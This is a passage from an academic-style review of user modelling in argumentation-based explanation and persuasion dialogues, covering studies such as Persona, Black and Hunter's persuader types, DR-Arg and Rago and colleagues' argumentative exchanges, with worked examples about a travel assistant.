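For each person, the researchers tried the user model with all 72 combinations of nine values of *s* and eight values of *r*. They kept the combination that best reproduced the person's rankings in earlier rounds and used it to predict the ranking in a later round.

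They measured the match with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones. They mainly report the share of participants with a correlation of at least 0.75. With four items and no ties, this means the predicted ranking was either identical to the participant's or differed only by a swap of two adjacent items. Four of the 24 possible rankings meet this standard, so random guessing would succeed about 17% of the time.

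Tang and colleagues compared Persona with two simplified versions of itself. One fitted a single pair of *s* and *r* to all participants. The other left out the weighting function and used the ratings as probabilities. They also adapted two of Hunter's update rules. These are the shares of participants with a correlation of at least 0.75:

| Round | Persona | Same *s* and *r* for everyone | No weighting | Hunter, ignoring attacks | Hunter, using attacks |
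|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37.5% | 35.3% | 32.6% | 26.1% | 24.5% |
| 3 | 39.1% | 35.9% | 35.3% | 25.0% | 26.6% |
| 4 | 40.8% | 33.7% | 38.0% | 24.5% | 36.4% |
| 5 | 46.7% | 45.1% | 45.1% | 33.7% | 35.9% |

For people who stopped after four rounds, the last row repeats their results from round 4.

All methods did better than chance, and Persona had the highest share in every round. Its predictions also improved with more data, as parameters fitted to three rounds predicted the fourth better than those fitted to one round (*p* < 0.001) or two (*p* = 0.015). But the model was still far off for a third of participants, whose correlation with Persona's ranking in round 4 was below 0.25.

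### How much personalisation added

Persona's lead over Hunter's rules was statistically significant in every round (*p* ≤ 0.006). However, the comparison favours Persona because the adapted rules ignore the confidence ratings and treat every new argument as certain. In the paper's example, just two arguments give one world a probability of 1 and the other three a probability of 0, so the order of those three is arbitrary. Tang and colleagues attribute the good result of one of Hunter's rules in round 4 to randomness in the ranking. They did not test Hunter's ambivalent rule, which adjusts belief by degrees and would have been a closer competitor.

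The simplified versions of Persona are a fairer comparison because they use the same ratings. Persona was significantly better than both in rounds 2, 3 and 4, but against the version without weighting, *p* was 0.047 in rounds 2 and 4, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. These tests were one-sided, meaning they tested only whether Persona was better. A two-sided test would double the value to 0.094. In round 4, the gap of 2.8 percentage points between Persona and the version without weighting amounts to five people.

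By round 5, Persona was no longer significantly better than the version with shared parameters (*p* = 0.640) or the one without weighting (*p* = 0.426). The first p-value is above 0.5, which in a one-sided test means that the shared version had a marginally higher average correlation. Tang and colleagues explain that Persona put more people in the top band, while the simpler versions put more in the band below.

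They also tested whether the methods could predict how people would rank the arguments. They included only participants who had ended the conversation themselves, because the others had just two relevant arguments to rank. Persona clearly beat another of Hunter's methods but was no better than its own version without weighting (*p* = 0.569).

The same tests cast doubt on the role of prospect theory. If people in general distort probabilities as the theory describes, a weighting function fitted to the whole group should improve on raw ratings. The group function made no significant difference to predictions of the four perspectives in any round, and it predicted beliefs in arguments significantly worse than raw ratings did (*p* = 0.001). Any benefit therefore came from fitting the function to individuals, which could simply mean that people use rating scales differently.

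Even the individual parameters are estimated from little data. After one round, Persona has only one ranking of four items. Without ties, the rank correlation can take only 11 values, so many of the 72 combinations must fit equally well. After three rounds, it has three such rankings, which are enough to improve some predictions but probably not to establish how a particular person perceives probability.

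The study also doesn't compare Persona with an obvious baseline, which is to predict that each participant's next ranking of the perspectives will match the one they gave after the previous round. This baseline might work well, because according to *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026), people who read comments on a topic often kept their initial stance, and more often than language models predicted. Persona would have to beat the baseline to show that it tracks changes in belief as well as stable opinions.

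### From recorded dialogues to better explanations

All of these tests used recorded conversations. Blitzcrank did not use the user model to choose its arguments, so the study doesn't show whether a more accurate model leads to better explanations. Participants' confidence in Blitzcrank's arguments rose from round to round, but Persona can't have caused this. Their average scores were 3.32 out of 5 for comprehension and 3.12 out of 5 for satisfaction, which Tang and colleagues describe as high levels of satisfaction.

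The designers still chose in advance the statements that the system could reason about, the replies that participants could give, the four perspectives and the uniform start. Like the menus in the tuition-fee trial, Persona would therefore miss an objection, such as travel sickness, that the designers had not included.

Speed could also be a problem. Persona took about 0.6 seconds per participant on a laptop, which Tang and colleagues consider fast enough for live use. That figure is for one combination of *s* and *r*, and trying all 72 one after another would take about 43 seconds. A live system would also have to translate between ordinary language and logic, and neither figure includes the time for that.

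The 2024 paper presented an earlier version of the method as a contribution to explainable planning. It used the same update and the same fictional venue, but a weighting function with one parameter, which Tversky and Kahneman had proposed in 1992:

trust = *x*^γ / (*x*^γ + (1 − *x*)^γ)^(1/γ).

The system applied this function only to the listener's trust in the system's arguments. For the listener's replies, it determined certainty from the wording, counting "I am certain that" as 0.9, for example, and "It's questionable whether" as 0.3.

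Of 150 people recruited, 143 completed the study satisfactorily, each doing two or three rounds. The method's correlation was at least 0.75 in 55% of cases, compared with 50% for the same update without weighting and 46% for a different update formula. Tang and colleagues tested whether participants' trust increased, but not whether these differences could be due to chance. The best value of γ, 0.7, came from the same participants' data. Persona's evaluation was stricter in this respect because it fitted the parameters to earlier rounds and tested them on later ones.

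The earlier paper discusses the method's limits more openly. It describes the work as early-stage, notes that the study covered only one topic, and acknowledges that the update assumes consistent and well-calibrated ratings. It also proposes adding a measure of the listener's overall trust in the system. This would help when a user who starts out curious becomes frustrated or sceptical partway through an explanation, a problem Mathur and Desai describe. Persona would record such a change as a loss of belief in whichever argument came next.

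Tang and colleagues left it to future work to choose arguments using the learned model, and no direct successor seems to have tested this yet. Vasileiou and Yeoh's later publications on related questions include two from 2026, one with Rago and Toni on agents that argue with people about decisions, and another on how people and language models differ in revising their beliefs. The robot in *Personalised Explanations in Long-term Human-Robot Interactions* (2025) does adapt its explanations. It stores information about each user and passes it to a language model, which adjusts the level of detail. Its developers have yet to test how this affects users.

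### Asking listeners what the user model got wrong

A system can learn from a rating that an argument has failed, but the listener has to supply the reason. In *Why don't you do what you said you would?*, Chen, van Riemsdijk and colleagues (2025) studied how assistants that support healthy habits can ask for this reason when their user model is incomplete. In one of their examples, John wants to go to the gym regularly but skips several sessions because of a deadline at work. If the assistant's user model includes only his goal, its reminders won't address the deadline.

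The study had 234 participants. Each told a chatbot about a health goal and three situations in which they might not stick to it. The chatbot picked one situation at random and asked about it in one of three ways:

- Open "why" questions asked what had influenced the choice, why that was important, what feeling it gave the person, and why.
- Targeted open questions asked about social aspects of the situation, its context and the person's values.
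- Multiple-choice questions covered the same three subjects but offered lists of answers.

The chatbot then summarised the answers, and participants rated the summary and the conversation:

| Average rating | "Why" questions | Targeted open questions | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the summary (1–5) | 4.03 | 4.06 | 3.96 |
| Completeness of the summary (1–5) | 4.12 | 4.17 | 3.78 |
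| Experience of the dialogue (1–7) | 4.13 | 4.37 | 4.41 |

Compared with targeted questions, multiple-choice questions led to significantly less complete summaries, and "why" questions led to a significantly worse experience. Accuracy did not differ significantly. People who answered "why" questions also reported less pride in their efforts, perhaps because they felt they were being asked for a justification. The negative reaction came mainly from people with a degree, who rated the experience 4.02, compared with 4.43 among those with a high-school education. However, only 17 people in the "why" group had a high-school education.

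Repeated "why" questions also became less productive. The first produced new information in 83% of cases and the fourth in only 27%. People rarely mentioned social or practical circumstances when answering these questions, but did so much more often when the chatbot asked about them directly.

The study tested how to collect information for a user model but did not test how to revise one. Participants described situations they expected to find difficult, so their reasons may differ from those they would have in the moment. The high ratings for accuracy are also unsurprising, since the chatbot filled a template with the participants' own answers.

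Chen and colleagues suggest combining multiple-choice questions for guidance with open questions for anything the options leave out. Persona could do the same. When a listener gives A a low rating, the assistant could ask whether they doubt that the train will be on time or have another reason for not taking it, and let them add their own reason. This would distinguish the two listeners who look identical from a single rating. The traveller with travel sickness could also mention it, but the system would then need to add a new statement to its language and work out how that statement affects the recommendation.

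## What happens when the user model is wrong

A listener can correct a user model only while the conversation lasts. Some systems use the model to decide when to stop, so if the model is wrong, they can end a conversation that was about to succeed. *Reasons and Options for Updating an Opponent Model in Persuasion Dialogues* (Black and Hunter, 2015) works out when this can happen. The paper's broader question is when a user model helps a system at all, which earlier work on argument strategies had not answered formally.

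### Three ways to use a user model

Black and Hunter's user model is a set of possibilities, each a complete list of the beliefs that the listener might hold, with no probabilities attached. The system tries to get the listener to accept a claim, called the topic, by asserting its own beliefs one at a time without repeating any. On each of their turns, the listener either accepts the topic, which ends the dialogue successfully, or passes. Black and Hunter assume that the listener answers honestly, believes everything the system asserts and learns nothing from anyone else during the dialogue.

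A scenario is accurate if the listener's real beliefs are among the possibilities at the start. Black and Hunter compare three kinds of persuader:

- An exhaustive persuader ignores the user model and stops only when it has nothing left to assert.
- A basic persuader adds each assertion to every possibility. It gives up as soon as none of the possibilities could lead to acceptance, whatever it went on to say.
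- A smart persuader does the same but also learns from a pass. It deletes every possibility under which the listener would already have accepted the topic.

An accurate user model provably stays accurate for both the basic and the smart persuader. When the system asserts something, the listener's real beliefs and the possibility that matches them both gain that statement. When the listener passes, the smart persuader deletes only possibilities that predicted acceptance, so the true one, which predicted a pass, remains.

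They then compare how the three persuaders fare when they assert the same beliefs in the same order:

| Exhaustive | Basic | Smart | If the scenario is accurate | If it is not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds | Possible | Possible |
| Fails | Fails | Fails | Possible | Possible |
| Succeeds | Fails | Fails | Impossible | Possible |
| Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails | Impossible | Possible |

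The other four combinations cannot occur. An accurate user model therefore saves time in this setting but doesn't persuade anyone who would otherwise have refused. If the dialogue fails, the smart persuader may stop sooner than the basic one, and the basic one sooner than the exhaustive one. With an inaccurate model, the smart persuader can fail to convince a listener whom the other two would have convinced, but the reverse never happens.

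The results depend on the assertions being made in the same order. In practice, a system would also use its user model to choose the order, and a bad order can make even an exhaustive persuader fail, because a later assertion can undo the effect of earlier ones.

### When every possibility has been ruled out

In Black and Hunter's main example, the system holds five unnamed beliefs, *a* to *e*. The listener holds only *b*, but the system thinks that they hold either {*a*, *b*} or {*a*, *c*}. The listener will accept the topic if their beliefs are exactly {*a*, *b*, *c*} or exactly {*b*, *c*, *d*}. A smart persuader that plans to assert *b*, then *c*, then *a* proceeds as follows:

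| Move | Listener's real beliefs | Possibilities in the user model |
|---|---|---|
| The system states the topic | {*b*} | {*a*, *b*}, {*a*, *c*} |
| The listener passes | {*b*} | {*a*, *b*}, {*a*, *c*} |
| The system asserts *b* | {*b*} | {*a*, *b*}, {*a*, *b*, *c*} |
| The listener passes | {*b*} | {*a*, *b*} |
| The system asserts *c* | {*b*, *c*} | {*a*, *b*, *c*} |
| The listener passes | {*b*, *c*} | None |
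| The system gives up | {*b*, *c*} | None |

The system's next assertion would have been *a*, which would have given the listener {*a*, *b*, *c*} and ended the dialogue successfully. The system never made that assertion because it stops when no possibility can lead to acceptance, and that condition is automatically met when the set of possibilities is empty.

An accurate set always contains the listener's real beliefs, so it can never become empty. If the set does become empty, one of the system's assumptions was false. Either the listener's beliefs were missing from the start, or the listener did not respond as the system assumed. The smart persuader instead treats an empty set as evidence that the listener cannot be persuaded.

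The same thing can happen in the earlier train example, where the assistant wrongly assumes the listener knows that rebuilt lines run on time. It says that the line was rebuilt and expects agreement. If this assumption is the only possibility it considers, a smart assistant gives up when the listener passes. A basic assistant keeps the failed possibility, so it still sees a chance of success and states the missing rule, which convinces the listener.

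In the example with five beliefs, Black and Hunter show a basic persuader giving up. By the paper's definition, it would also continue, because {*a*, *b*, *c*} remains in its model and still leads to acceptance. Their later examples show the difference between the persuaders correctly.

### Mistakes that leave no trace

In one of these examples, the listener holds {*a*, *b*}, and the system considers {*b*, *e*}, {*b*, *d*} and {*c*} possible. The listener accepts the topic given {*b*, *c*}, {*a*, *b*, *d*}, {*a*, *b*, *e*} or {*a*, *b*, *d*, *e*}. The system asserts *a* and the listener passes. A smart persuader deletes the two possibilities under which the listener would have accepted. That leaves {*a*, *c*}, where no further assertion would lead to acceptance, so it gives up, while the other two persuaders assert *e* and succeed. The remaining possibility fits everything the listener has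 done, so a system that checked only for an empty set would miss the mistake.

A wrong user model can also prevent the system from saying anything. In another example, the listener holds {*b*, *e*}, but the system considers only {*a*, *b*} and {*b*, *c*} possible. The listener would accept the topic given {*a*, *c*, *d*} or {*b*, *d*, *e*}. Since {*a*, *c*, *d*} lacks *b*, and {*b*, *d*, *e*} lacks *a* and *c*, the system cannot reach either set by adding beliefs to the ones it considers possible. The basic and smart persuaders therefore both stop without asserting anything. An exhaustive persuader that began with *d* would have succeeded immediately.

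Omissions are less harmful when the system holds the missing beliefs too. Black and Hunter prove that if a possibility is wrong only because it leaves out some of the listener's beliefs, a basic persuader will give up too early only if the system lacks at least one of them. If the system has them all, its search for things it could still say already includes them. The greater danger comes from information that the listener has and the system lacks, such as the traveller's travel sickness.

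Even if the smart persuader starts with an accurate model of the listener, it can still go wrong if the listener doesn't behave as assumed. A listener who is convinced but reluctant to admit it will pass, and the system will then delete the true possibility from its model. The same happens if the listener believes a statement but doesn't see how it bears on the topic. In Polberg and Hunter's flu-vaccine dialogues, people often missed the connections that the researchers had intended between arguments.

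### What to do instead of giving up

The simplest alternative is to continue as an exhaustive persuader would, but this takes more of the listener's time. With five beliefs to assert, a failed dialogue lasts 13 moves, compared with seven for the smart persuader in the first example.

*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) discusses robots that infer what people want from what they do. It recommends that a robot stop relying on its model of a person and return to a safe default if the person makes a choice that the model treated as impossible. For an explanation system, the default might be a complete explanation that assumes very little about the listener.

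The system could also widen the set of possibilities. In the example with the empty set, suppose it adds every set of beliefs that differs from one of its original guesses by a single belief, then replays the conversation to see which sets fit the listener's three passes. Three possibilities for the listener's current beliefs remain: {*b*, *c*}, {*a*, *b*, *c*, *d*} and {*a*, *b*, *c*, *e*}. Only {*b*, *c*} can still lead to acceptance, by adding either *a* or *d*. The system would therefore assert one of them, and it would succeed because {*b*, *c*} happens to be correct. However, widening cannot add a belief that the system has no way to represent.

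Asking a question may be quicker, and Black and Hunter mention it as a subject for future work. To find out which possibility is right, a system would normally ask about something on which they differ. In the example, it might ask whether the listener believes *b*. The listener would say yes, and the system would settle on {*a*, *b*}, which is wrong. Asking about *a* would immediately show that both possibilities are false, because both contain *a* and the listener would say no. To test its user model, a system should therefore sometimes ask about beliefs that all the possibilities share.

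### Judging how well any possibility fits

Probabilities avoid abrupt deletions, but they can hide the problem. Suppose the system starts with equal confidence in {*a*, *b*} and {*a*, *c*} and allows a 5% chance that an answer will differ from the one it predicts. The listener has passed three times. {*a*, *b*} predicted two of these passes and {*a*, *c*} only one, so the probabilities of the three answers are:

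- 0.95² × 0.05 ≈ 0.045 if the listener started with {*a*, *b*};
- 0.95 × 0.05² ≈ 0.002 if they started with {*a*, *c*}.

After comparing the two possibilities, the system assigns a 95% probability to {*a*, *b*}, which is false. It can detect the mistake only by checking how probable each possibility made the three passes. A possibility that predicted all three would have given them a probability of 0.95³ ≈ 0.86, so even the better of the two fits badly.

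Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, build this check into a robot arm. In their example, a person pushes the arm down because they want it to carry cups close to the table, but the robot has no concept of distance from the table among the goals it considers. Most such robots would pick whichever known goal fits the push best. Theirs assumes that the probability of a push *u*, given a goal θ, is proportional to

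exp(−β × the cost of *u* under θ).

If β is 0, the person's pushes are random with respect to the goal, and the higher β is, the more closely they follow it. The robot estimates β and θ together. If β is low for every goal, none of the goals explains the push well, and the robot should learn little from it. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018), an earlier paper on the method, reports that learning less from such pushes reduced unintended learning in a study where people physically corrected a robot.

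Bobu and colleagues note that the check can fail when a wrong goal explains the person's input fairly well. The robot then treats the mismatch as slight noise, when in fact the person's goal is missing from its set. A richer set of goals makes this error more likely, because one of them will usually come close. The robot may then need much more input to rule out every goal, and a dialogue of three or four turns provides very little.

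A user model can be wrong even when the person's behaviour looks normal. Freedman and colleagues describe a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in flashy packaging because they didn't notice the cheaper pack. A robot that assumes they saw both would infer that they like flashy packaging and paying more. An explanation system makes the same kind of mistake if it assumes that a listener who raised no objection considered and rejected every objection. In simulations by Freedman and colleagues, some kinds of wrong assumption about a person's options made no difference on average, while the worst could lead the robot to infer the opposite of what the person wanted.

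### Models of models, and arguments nobody has listed

*Opponent Models with Uncertainty for Strategic Argumentation* (Rienstra, Thimm and Oren, 2013) lets a system represent uncertainty about the listener before the dialogue begins. Its recursive user model records which arguments the listener is assumed to know, which arguments the listener is assumed to think the system knows, and so on.

These extra levels can change which objections the system predicts. A traveller who thinks the assistant hasn't heard about the failing signals may expect that objection to succeed and be keener to raise it, while one who thinks the assistant has a good answer may not bother. An assistant that records only what the traveller knows would predict the same behaviour from both.

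Rienstra and colleagues developed three versions of the approach. The simplest uses one recursive model to find the best move. Another attaches probabilities to different models of the other party and looks for the move with the best expected outcome. The most elaborate adds virtual arguments, which are outside the system's own knowledge but which it assumes exist. In their experiments, the added detail improved an agent's performance in dialogues.

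Suppose a traveller says "that line is often late" and the assistant has two possible replies. It could say that the line was rebuilt, but there is a 30% chance that the traveller will answer that the signals keep failing. It could also suggest an earlier train, to which it knows no objection. If each reply succeeds unless the traveller has an answer to it, the chance of success is 0.7 for mentioning the rebuilt line and 1 for suggesting the earlier train, so the assistant suggests the earlier train. If we add a virtual argument against the earlier train, to represent a 40% chance that the traveller has an objection the assistant doesn't know about, that suggestion's chance of success falls to 0.6 and mentioning the rebuilt line becomes the better choice.

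The system needs some basis for the 40%, and records of unlisted objections, like those from the tuition-fee trial, could provide a rough figure. But Black, Coles and Hampson (2017), in *Planning for Persuasion*, note that the system must also know exactly which arguments a virtual argument attacks and which attack it. They conclude that a virtual argument works like an ordinary argument that only the other party can use. It can therefore make the system more careful, but it doesn't supply an answer to the travel sickness objection.

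### Planning for whatever the listener says

Black and colleagues' system looks for a strategy that succeeds whatever the listener chooses to say, whereas many systems rely on an assumption about how the listener will choose among the available objections. It still needs a set of possible listeners, each with a probability, and it picks the strategy that maximises the total probability of the listeners with whom it is certain to succeed. This resembles the explanations that work for every user model in a set, except that the listener can argue back.

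The system searches only for simple strategies, which fix a sequence of moves in advance. It makes the next move in the sequence only if the goal does not currently stand. With six arguments, there are more than 10⁵⁷ possible strategies but only 1,081 simple ones.

Black and colleagues give an abstract example, which the travel assistant can illustrate. The assistant recommends the train, and there are three possible listeners:

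- one who knows only that the line is often late (probability 0.4);
- one who knows only that tickets are expensive (0.5);
- one who knows both (0.1).

The assistant can answer the first objection by saying that the line was rebuilt, and the second by mentioning a discount that applies while engineers test the new signals. But the listener can work out from the second answer that the rebuilt line may not be reliable yet, which undermines the first.

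| What the assistant says | Probability of guaranteed success |
|---|---|
| The recommendation and the rebuilt line | 0.4 |
| The recommendation, the rebuilt line and the discount, all at once | 0.5 |
| The recommendation and the rebuilt line, then the discount if needed | 0.9 |

The best strategy fails only if the listener knows both objections. A listener who worries only about delays never hears about the discount, and so never learns about the signal tests. A listener who worries only about the price hears about the tests, but has no objection about delays that the tests could revive.

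Black and colleagues tested the method on difficult argument graphs in which the same argument could help or harm the system, depending on what the listener knew. In the "cycle" graphs, the system's arguments attack one another in a ring. The "ladder" graphs consist of two linked chains. These are the probabilities of guaranteed success for the best simple strategies:

| Graph | Arguments | Listener's arguments known | Eight possible listeners | No information about the listener |
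|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cycle | 9 | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Cycle | 11 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| Cycle | 13 | 0.28 | 0.23 | At least 0.20 |
| Ladder | 9 | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| Ladder | 11 | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| Ladder | 13 | 0.79 | 0.76 | At least 0.69 |

The columns for known arguments and for eight possible listeners are averages over 100 random user models. In the last column, the system treats every combination of the listener's potential arguments as equally likely. Knowing more about the listener can't reduce the best achievable success rate, so where a better-informed system scores lower, the difference must come from which listeners were sampled.

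Even so, the structure of the graph mattered more than the user model. On the ladder graphs, a system with no information about the listener still had a strategy guaranteed to succeed against about 70% of listeners. The actual chance of success could be higher, since a listener may not use the best objection. But it falls when listeners can derive new arguments from what they hear. On the 11-argument ladder graph with four possible listeners, the chance of success dropped from 0.66 to 0.47 when listeners could derive up to two new arguments.

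The method's search is too slow for large graphs. With 13 arguments and no information about the listener, it did not finish within an hour, so the table gives the best results found by then. Black and colleagues cite a study that found an average of 11 arguments in online debates, but the tuition-fee system needed more than 100 for each side. They also say they do not aim to model human persuasion. They count a dialogue as successful if Dung's grounded semantics accepts the goal, but in the tuition-fee trial this did not ensure that people were persuaded.

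The guarantee covers any choice the listener makes from the arguments in the user model, but it no longer holds if the listener raises an argument that isn't in the model. Black and colleagues suggest that the system should then update its model and plan again, but they leave how to do this to future work.

### A strategy that needs no information about the listener

*A Heuristic Strategy for Persuasion Dialogues* (Murphy, Black and Luck, 2016) describes a system that chooses arguments using only the structure of the argument graph, without estimating what the listener believes. It gives priority to arguments close to the topic, because a distant argument affects the topic only if the listener also knows all the arguments in between.

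The system follows each chain of attacks back from the topic. An argument *d* steps away scores 1/2^*d* if *d* is even, because it supports the topic, and −1/2^*d* if *d* is odd, because it counts against it:

| Argument | Steps from the topic | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Take the train | 0 | 1 |
| The line is often late | 1 | −0.5 |
| The line was rebuilt | 2 | 0.25 |
| The signals keep failing | 3 | −0.125 |
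| Engineers have repaired the signals | 4 | 0.0625 |

If an argument lies on several chains, the system adds up its scores. A reply that answers two separate objections to the topic would score 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. One that answers an objection but also undermines another of the system's replies would score 0.25 − 0.125 = 0.125. The system asserts its arguments in order of score until the listener accepts the topic or it has no arguments left. This makes it an exhaustive persuader, so it can't lose a listener by wrongly judging that they can't be persuaded.

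Murphy and colleagues tested the strategy on simulated listeners who each knew a random selection of arguments. In graphs with eight arguments, it succeeded more often than asserting arguments in random order. Its success rate declined slightly as graphs grew. Computing the scores took only 0.77 seconds with 50 arguments. They did not compare it with a strategy based on a user model, so the tests don't show how accurate such a model would have to be to outperform this strategy.

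An assistant that ignores the listener also mentions the rebuilt line to everyone, including travellers who had never thought about delays. The scores depend on a graph of every argument that might matter, including those that only the listener knows. If travel sickness is missing from the graph, a traveller who suffers from it may hear everything the assistant knows about the line and its signals without learning anything that helps.

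## Explanation dialogues that need no user model

A system doesn't have to predict a listener's objections if its dialogue protocol lets the listener raise them. DR-Arg, the explanation system by Vasileiou and colleagues, waits for a question or an objection, then searches its own knowledge for an argument that answers it. It doesn't estimate what the listener believes.

### Moves and rules in DR-Arg

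The system and the listener each have a knowledge base that the other cannot see. The system's knowledge base contains information about the task, and the listener's, which may be empty, contains what they think the system's contains. Each party also has a public record of its statements, which the other can use in counterarguments.

The dialogue opens with the listener asking about a decision that follows from the system's knowledge base but not from their own. The two then take turns, making one move each:

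| Move | Who can make it | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Query | Listener | The system has used the statement as a premise, the listener hasn't asked about it before, and it doesn't follow from their knowledge base |
| Support | System | The listener has just made a query, and the system has a new argument for the statement |
| Refute | Both | The speaker has a new argument against something the other party has argued |
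| Understand | Both | The speaker has no other move left |

The listener refutes if they can. If they can't, they query if possible and otherwise say "understand". The system answers a query if there is one, refutes if it can, and otherwise says "understand". Both prefer arguments with fewer premises. The dialogue ends when the listener says "understand". This must happen eventually, because the knowledge bases are finite, neither party may repeat itself, and "understand" is available when no other move is left.

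In the train example, suppose the assistant also has a notice from the rail operator (*n*) and the rule that the notice shows the line was rebuilt (*n* → *r*). The listener assumes the assistant, like everyone else, knows that the line is often late.

| | Speaker | Move | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Listener | Query | Why take the train? |
| 2 | Assistant | Support | A: it will get you there on time |
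| 3 | Listener | Refute | B: that line is often late, so it won't |
| 4 | Assistant | Refute | C: the line was rebuilt and now runs on time |
| 5 | Listener | Query | Was it really rebuilt? |
| 6 | Assistant | Support | The operator's notice confirms it |
| 7 | Listener | Understand | |

The assistant gives C because the listener has just said B. It never gave C when it used the fixed user model that omitted B. The formal definitions also allow some odd moves, such as supporting *r* with *r* itself, but Vasileiou and colleagues leave these out of their worked example.

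The listener states the objection because the rules don't let them say "understand" while they still have a counterargument, whereas real listeners can keep an objection to themselves.

### What the guarantee of success covers

Vasileiou and colleagues prove that every finished dialogue succeeds, meaning that everything the listener asked about now follows from their knowledge base. To get there, the listener adds the premises of the system's arguments, starting with the latest, and drops old statements that conflict with them. In the train example, this takes three steps:

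1. Adding *n* and *n* → *r* yields *r*.
2. Adding *r* and *r* → ¬*l* contradicts *l*, so the listener drops *l*.
3. Adding *p* and *p* → *t* yields *t*. The old rule *l* → ¬*p* can stay, because *l* is gone.

If the listener had heard only A, they could have restored consistency by dropping either *l* or *l* → ¬*p*. In the dialogue they also hear C, which directly contradicts *l*, so they drop *l*.

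The proof relies on the listener adopting whatever the system says. Even if the dialogue had stopped after A, adding A's premises would have produced *t* and counted as success, so the theorem can't show that answering objections helps. Assuming that the listener adopts these statements does fit the system's aim, because the knowledge base represents the listener's picture of the system's reasoning, and the listener can update that picture without agreeing with the decision.

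To measure understanding by degrees, Vasileiou and colleagues compare the two knowledge bases. They average two overlap scores, one for the statements in the knowledge bases and one for the basic facts that follow from them. Each score is twice the number of shared items divided by the total number of items on both sides. For the train dialogue, the result is

½ × (12/13 + 10/10) ≈ 0.96.

After A alone, the score would be 0.60 or 0.47, depending on which belief the listener dropped. But the assistant could also reach 0.96 by stating its entire knowledge base, so saying more raises the score.

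The computational experiments compared DR-Arg with the hitting-set method for model reconciliation, which is designed to keep explanations as short as possible. They used randomly generated knowledge bases with 200 to 800,000 formulas and four levels of conflict. DR-Arg increased similarity more in 62 of the 64 settings. In the setting with the largest knowledge bases and the most conflict, similarity rose by 67.6% with DR-Arg and by 37.8% with the hitting-set method's single explanation. The DR-Arg dialogue in that setting took 556 moves, far more than a person would be willing to complete.

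### The Roomie study

Vasileiou and colleagues also tested DR-Arg with people, using the story of Roomie, the home robot that has lost its internet connection. Of 100 people recruited online, 97 finished. All of them started with the question "Why are you disconnected?" One group then received a single explanation, computed on the assumption that they knew what was in the story. The other group could choose from four follow-up questions and stop whenever they liked.

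Afterwards, everyone answered four multiple-choice questions about what was wrong with Roomie, with a bonus for correct answers, and rated their satisfaction.

| | Single explanation | DR-Arg, everyone | DR-Arg, one question asked | DR-Arg, several questions asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 49 | 48 | 11 | 37 |
| Comprehension (out of 4) | 0.30 | 2.60 | 1.18 | 3.02 |
| Satisfaction (out of 5) | 2.94 | 3.57 | 3.09 | 3.74 |

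The differences between the two main groups were statistically significant. The gap in comprehension is very large, but the score of 0.30 is suspiciously low, since each question had four options and random guessing would average 1.0. Something in the story or the explanation must have led this group towards wrong answers.

The test also suited the dialogue because it asked about four separate causes: a hardware lock, an expired licence, a low battery and an outdated app. Participants who asked more questions had more chances to learn these causes, but a single message listing all four might have worked just as well. The study therefore shows that the dialogue conveyed more than one minimal explanation, but not that the back-and-forth itself improved understanding.

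DR-Arg had no user model in this study, but its designers still had to anticipate what participants would want to ask. They wrote the four questions in advance, and participants could not ask any others. Vasileiou and colleagues list the lack of personalisation as a limitation and suggest adapting the arguments to each user, which would require a user model.

### Exchanging arguments until the verdicts agree

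*Interactive Explanations by Conflict Resolution via Argumentative Exchanges* (Rago, Li and Toni, 2023) treats explanation as a disagreement in which either side may change its verdict, whereas in DR-Arg the system's decision is never in question. The system and the listener each have a private graph of arguments linked by attacks and supports, and each gives every argument a starting weight between 0 and 1. They share arguments with each other but not weights. Each also announces its verdict on the main claim, which is positive above 0.5 and negative below it.

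In the paper's examples, a formula called DF-QuAD calculates the strength of each argument. It first combines the strengths *v*₁, *v*₂, … of all the attackers into one number:

*a* = 1 − (1 − *v*₁)(1 − *v*₂)…

It combines the supporters into a number *s* in the same way. An argument with starting weight *w* then has the strength

*w* − *w*(*a* − *s*) if *a* ≥ *s*,

*w* + (1 − *w*)(*s* − *a*) if *s* > *a*.

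Here are the weights from the paper's example, applied to a traveller who wants to drive and an assistant that advises against it:

| Argument | Role | Assistant's weight | Listener's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive to the meeting | Main claim | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Parking is hard to find | Attacks driving | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Driving is quicker | Supports driving | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| There is a street market today | Supports the parking argument | 0.6 | Not known |
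| The office has a car park | Attacks the parking argument | Not known | 0.6 |
| The motorway is clear | Supports "driving is quicker" | Not known | 0.5 |

For the assistant, the market raises the parking argument to 0.92, so driving scores 0.7 − 0.7 × (0.92 − 0.4) ≈ 0.34. For the listener, the car park lowers the parking argument to 0.32 and the clear motorway raises "driving is quicker" to 0.6, so driving scores 0.71 and the two disagree.

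The assistant now mentions the market. If the listener gives this a weight of 1, their score for driving falls to 0.43 and they agree with the assistant. If they give it only 0.2, the score stays at 0.65 and they reply. The car park is their strongest argument, but it raises the score for driving to only 0.42 in the assistant's graph, so the assistant still advises against driving. The weaker argument about the motorway raises that score to 0.55, and the assistant changes its verdict.

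The listener finds the better reply by calculating how much each argument would change the verdict on the arguments shared so far. They have to use their own weights because they can't see the assistant's. A system that chooses arguments this way also assumes that the listener weighs arguments as it does. Rago and colleagues leave explicit models of the listener to future work.

### Simulated exchanges and simulated bias

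Rago and colleagues ran 1,000 simulated exchanges for each combination of behaviours. Each side knew 15 arguments from a pool of 30 and gave them random weights. The researchers imitated confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, by subtracting a constant from the weight the simulated person gave each newly learned argument.

Without this bias, the system resolved 13.9% of disagreements when it presented up to four arguments at once and the person never replied. With a deduction of 0.4, it resolved 5.3%. The next table uses a deduction of 0.2 throughout, and its last column is the product of the two before it.

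| How the system argues | Weight it gives the person's arguments | Disagreements resolved | Share of these in which the person adopted the system's verdict | Person adopted the system's verdict, out of all exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to four arguments at once, no replies | None heard | 8.6% | 100% | 8.6% |
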